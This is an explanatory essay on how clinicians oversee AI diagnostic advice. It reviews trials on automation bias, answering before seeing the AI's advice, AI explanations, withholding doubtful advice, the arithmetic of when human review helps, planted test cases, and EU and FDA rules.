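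Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the first of these steps, deciding before seeing the AI's answer, with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, then 50%, and 0% on the last ten.

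With the AI's help, participants were right on 81% of the first ten recordings and 58% of the last ten. Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The answer-first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so these participants were abandoning right answers they had already given.

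That is the opposite of what one would expect if people anchor on their own first answer, but it makes more sense given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI should be right in 86% of their disagreements, so switching to its answer is sensible. The physician's mistake is to keep believing the 96% figure. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that many blamed themselves for the disagreements. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly.

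The result for the last ten recordings needs some caution because the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the trainee-teacher experiment, in which answering first gave good protection against misleading advice. One difference is that the trainee teachers could reread a written scenario for reasons to stand by their answer, while a physician who thinks a murmur is faintly audible has much less evidence to support that judgement. Answering first may therefore work best where people can check the evidence and have an accurate idea of how good the AI is.

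Even where it does not improve the answer, it may help by giving the hospital a record of how accurate clinicians are without AI and by keeping them in practice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial with medical students in China that is relevant to the second benefit. One AI tool asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, while another gave answers on request. A week after the students lost access to the tools, 24.6% of those who had started with the questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. One case is weak evidence of skill, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students.

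### Reasons from the AI

Clinicians might catch more mistakes if the AI explained its advice. In a 2026 trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

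| Format of the advice | AI's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

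The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was sound from those in which it was faulty.

Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses followed wrong advice much more often, although Conti and colleagues expected such a list to protect against premature closure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking about diagnoses that are not among them. If so, the list changes where the radiologist stops searching but does not make the search more thorough.

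Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped them judge whether the advice was right. But the step-by-step advice was also the most accurate, so radiologists would have gained more from it even if they had not read the reasoning. This format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for accuracy, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 96% of the time with lists.

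Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). If they had been checking the reasoning, one would expect faulty reasoning to deter some of them. The figure for wrong advice in this format comes from only four cases.

Visual explanations have done no better. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy recovered little when the clinicians were also shown which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used. Clinicians can see from a highlighted area where the evidence came from, but not why it should indicate pneumonia.

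### Reasons from the clinician

Applied to AI, Feinstein's justification rule would have clinicians write down why they accept or reject its advice.

One of the planted errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial, which Bihorac recounts, shows how this could help. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS, citing an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that was not in the case. A physician who had to name the finding that pointed to ALS would have looked for the electromyogram and found that there wasn't one.

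A rule that requires clinicians to write reasons has to cover both accepting and rejecting the AI's advice. If they must write a reason only when they override the software, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish the case, and the rule will encourage over-reliance. But at 15 seconds each, writing reasons for 1,000 cases takes more than four hours, and busy clinicians will soon start pasting in the same sentence. A hospital could save time by asking for reasons only when the clinician's first answer differs from the AI's, but it would then learn nothing about the cases in which both made the same mistake.

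Researchers could test the rule by randomly assigning clinicians to give no reasons, reasons for overrides only, or reasons for every decision. If writing reasons makes people check, both detrimental adherence and detrimental overrides should fall among clinicians who give reasons for every decision. If it only adds work, clinicians who give reasons only for overrides should accept more advice, both right and wrong.

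### Withholding doubtful advice

Another approach is to withhold bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with sudden breathing failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present, and chose treatments. An AI scored each disease separately. For one group of clinicians, it withheld scores likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

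The table covers only the judgements for which the AI's score was usually wrong.

| | Diagnoses correct | Diseases missed | Treatments correct | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 63% | 39% | 62% | 31% |
| With all the AI's scores | 53% | 44% | 50% | 41% |
| With misleading scores withheld | 62% | 46% | 55% | 42% |

Withholding the scores returned diagnostic accuracy almost to its level without AI, but clinicians made fewer false-positive diagnoses and missed more diseases. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

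Every clinician in this group had first ticked a box to confirm that a withheld score did not mean the disease was absent, but understanding the rule evidently wasn't enough. The researchers suggest availability as one explanation, because the diseases with a score on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the one without.

The safeguard still looks worthwhile overall in this experiment. Of the AI's 135 predictions, 28 were mostly wrong and 107 mostly right. When the results for treatment are weighted by these numbers, clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own, 75% with all the scores and 77% with the misleading ones withheld. But that is a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. Software in a hospital would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would miss the ones it made with high confidence.

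### When review makes the answers worse

All of these safeguards assume that a reviewer improves on the AI's answers. Whether that is true depends on how good the AI is.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and a clinician reviews every one. The clinician corrects half of the wrong answers but changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones.

| Wrong answers from the AI | Corrected by the clinician | Right answers spoiled | Net effect of review | Right after review |
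|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 35 | +115 | 815 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | +5 | 905 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | −39 | 941 |

The clinician is equally skilled in each row. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Review stops helping when the two balance:

break-even error rate = share of right answers spoiled / (share of right answers spoiled + share of wrong answers corrected)

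Here, that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. If the AI is wrong on 20 cases, the clinician must wrongly change no more than about 1% of its right answers for review to break even.

Experiments have already produced this pattern. In the first part of Schlicker and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 90% of the recordings, while the participants who reviewed its answers were right on 81%. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including the group that rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

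The two rates will probably change as models improve. Clinicians may check less as errors become rarer, but they may also reject fewer right answers as they learn to trust the system. If clinicians corrected only 20% of the wrong answers and changed only 1% of the right ones to wrong ones, reviewing the AI with 20 errors would still add about six errors overall.

Counting answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If the 10 corrected errors are missed cancers and the 49 new ones are unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the review. The review is worthwhile if a corrected error is on average at least about five times as harmful as a new one. Differences in harm are also a reason to review alarms and all-clears differently. A clinic that worries most about missed cancers could let clinicians add a suspicion to any case but require a second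 opinion before they dismiss an alarm.

The risk that software will break is another argument for reviewing every case, but a regular audit would guard against it with less work. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 cases a month for 11 months, then malfunctions and is wrong on 300 in the twelfth. Reviewing every case would lose 429 right answers over the first 11 months and gain 115 in the twelfth. If an auditor instead checked 100 random cases a month and investigated whenever six or more were wrong, they would investigate 94% of the time if the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, and less than 2% of the time if it stayed the same. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a failing system.

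### Measuring each reviewer

To use this arithmetic, a hospital needs to know how often its own clinicians correct wrong advice and override right advice. It could find out by planting test cases, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and record whether the screener notices. The hospital could add old cases with a known diagnosis to a radiologist's list, attach right advice to some and wrong advice to others, and reveal each test as soon as the radiologist answered.

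The measurement needs many cases. If a radiologist follows 6 of 20 wrong suggestions, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they reject 1 of 20 right suggestions, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to 25%. Even 10 rejections in 200 leave a range of 2% to 9%. That is too wide when the AI is very accurate, because the usefulness of review then depends on whether the radiologist rejects 1% or 5% of the right suggestions.

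Mixing the tests into ordinary work avoids the problem of test sets full of wrong advice, because errors stay rare, but it takes time. A radiologist who reads 50 cases a day, with wrong advice planted in one of every 100, needs 40 working days to see 20 planted errors. Testing with invented cases is quicker. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used a language model to write patient scenarios, which experts then checked, and suggests that institutions could use such simulations to see how clinicians and an AI interact before introducing the AI. However, its scenarios described the images in words, so they could not show whether a radiologist would overlook a faint mass.

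Clinicians should see both how often they reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Feedback on ignored alerts seemed to help at Penda Health, but a hospital that reported only those would push clinicians towards accepting everything. Feedback may not be enough on its own, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. Researchers could test whether feedback works by planting cases for every reviewer and giving the results to a random half.

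### Dividing the work

If review costs more right answers than it saves, a hospital might stop asking people and software to do the same task. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. They argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, and describe three ways to separate the roles:

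- The AI does the first part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between them, for example by using the first for chest X-rays at night and the second when teaching residents.

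The old errors can recur in each arrangement. In the first, the AI's summary of a patient's records can sway a radiologist just as the histories did in Elmore and Feinstein's study, so a summary that leaves out a lump could mislead the radiologist even without offering a diagnosis. The second still depends on the radiologist checking the drafted report carefully before signing it. In the third, nobody looks at the cases the AI has cleared. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations favour sending most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, but Rajpurkar and Topol themselves want pilot programmes to measure accuracy and patients' outcomes first.

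Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) divide work between physicians and AI according to how well each performs. Their framework has four zones, and the choices in the paper's title are trust, scrutiny or collaboration. If, hypothetically, an AI is right on 95% of routine fractures and physicians on 80%, physicians will usually do best to accept its answer. If the figures are reversed, they should examine its advice closely. If both are right 80% of the time but make different mistakes, they can do better together than either alone. If both are usually wrong, another test would be more useful to the patient than a second opinion.

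Physicians in the same specialty differ too much for a hospital to apply this by specialty alone. In Elmore and colleagues' study, the radiologist who caught the fewest cancers should probably defer to software that the radiologist who caught the most should question. A hospital could use the planted test cases to identify who should defer, but a rule that gives colleagues different amounts of authority over the same software would be awkward to introduce.

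The division also has to cover software that acts. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from providing information to managing a patient's care over time. Liu and Liu distinguish software that prepares an order for a clinician to authorise from software that carries out orders within set limits without asking about each case. For the first kind, they want the clinician's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A physician who approves 40 prepared orders with a quick click on each would not meet that standard. Liu and Liu present their scheme as a proposal that still needs independent evaluation, and say that the lower levels of autonomy may remain the right choice for some tasks.

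Better diagnosis by AI would not settle who should choose the treatment. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions even if AI surpasses them at diagnosis, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances and accept the risk. The 1,000-case example does not contradict this, because it assumes that each case has one right answer, which is often not true of a choice between surgery and waiting.

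### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

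On the evidence so far, awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since even physicians trained to use AI did worse with flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Article 14 also doesn't cover the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, so a hospital could comply even if its clinicians did this hundreds of times.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Both dates come from an amendment that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the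 technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

Article 14 may never apply directly to most diagnostic software. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The 2026 amendment made the same move for machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to machines directly, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, and the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal for medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Whether a duty to guard against automation bias survives the move will depend on the final text.

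In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so CAD remains a device. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered automation bias more likely when a decision is urgent and when software gives a single answer instead of a list.

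The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The guidance still treats urgent decisions as a problem, because clinicians may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 preference for lists was reasonable at the time, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong advice more often when it came in a list. Clinicians also may not review the basis for a recommendation even when they can.

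### People who review AI output outside medicine

Much of this may also apply to a programmer who checks AI-written code or an official who decides whether to act on a fraud alert, because neither the calculation of when review helps nor the effect of the base rate is specific to medicine. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, only about 15 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent. An official who makes the inverse error, and takes the 90% to be the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, will treat the other 85 claims as probably fraudulent too.

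Dependence neglect could be a bigger problem outside medicine than in it. A programmer may ask a second AI model to check the first one's code and treat its approval as independent confirmation. If both models were trained on similar code, they may miss the same errors. The programmer can make the second check more informative by withholding the first model's explanation, just as a physician can withhold their own diagnosis until the AI has given one.

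Some of the evidence comes from non-clinicians, including Buçinca and colleagues' participants and the trainee teachers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* also cites a wildlife conservation task in which withholding wrong AI advice reduced the harm from that advice. Participants saw either all of the AI's output or none, so they could not mistake a gap in the output for an all-clear.

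The results of the medical experiments are least likely to carry over to long pieces of work. A mammogram gets one grade, but a legal brief or a program can contain several mistakes, and a reviewer can fix three and miss a fourth. This makes it harder to tell whether the reviewer followed the AI or overruled it, and harder to plant realistic errors. Reviewers who can only approve or reject the whole document also have no reason to keep looking after the first mistake. Croskerry's rule about looking for a second fracture would be easy to adapt, for example by having reviewers go through the document again after each error they find.
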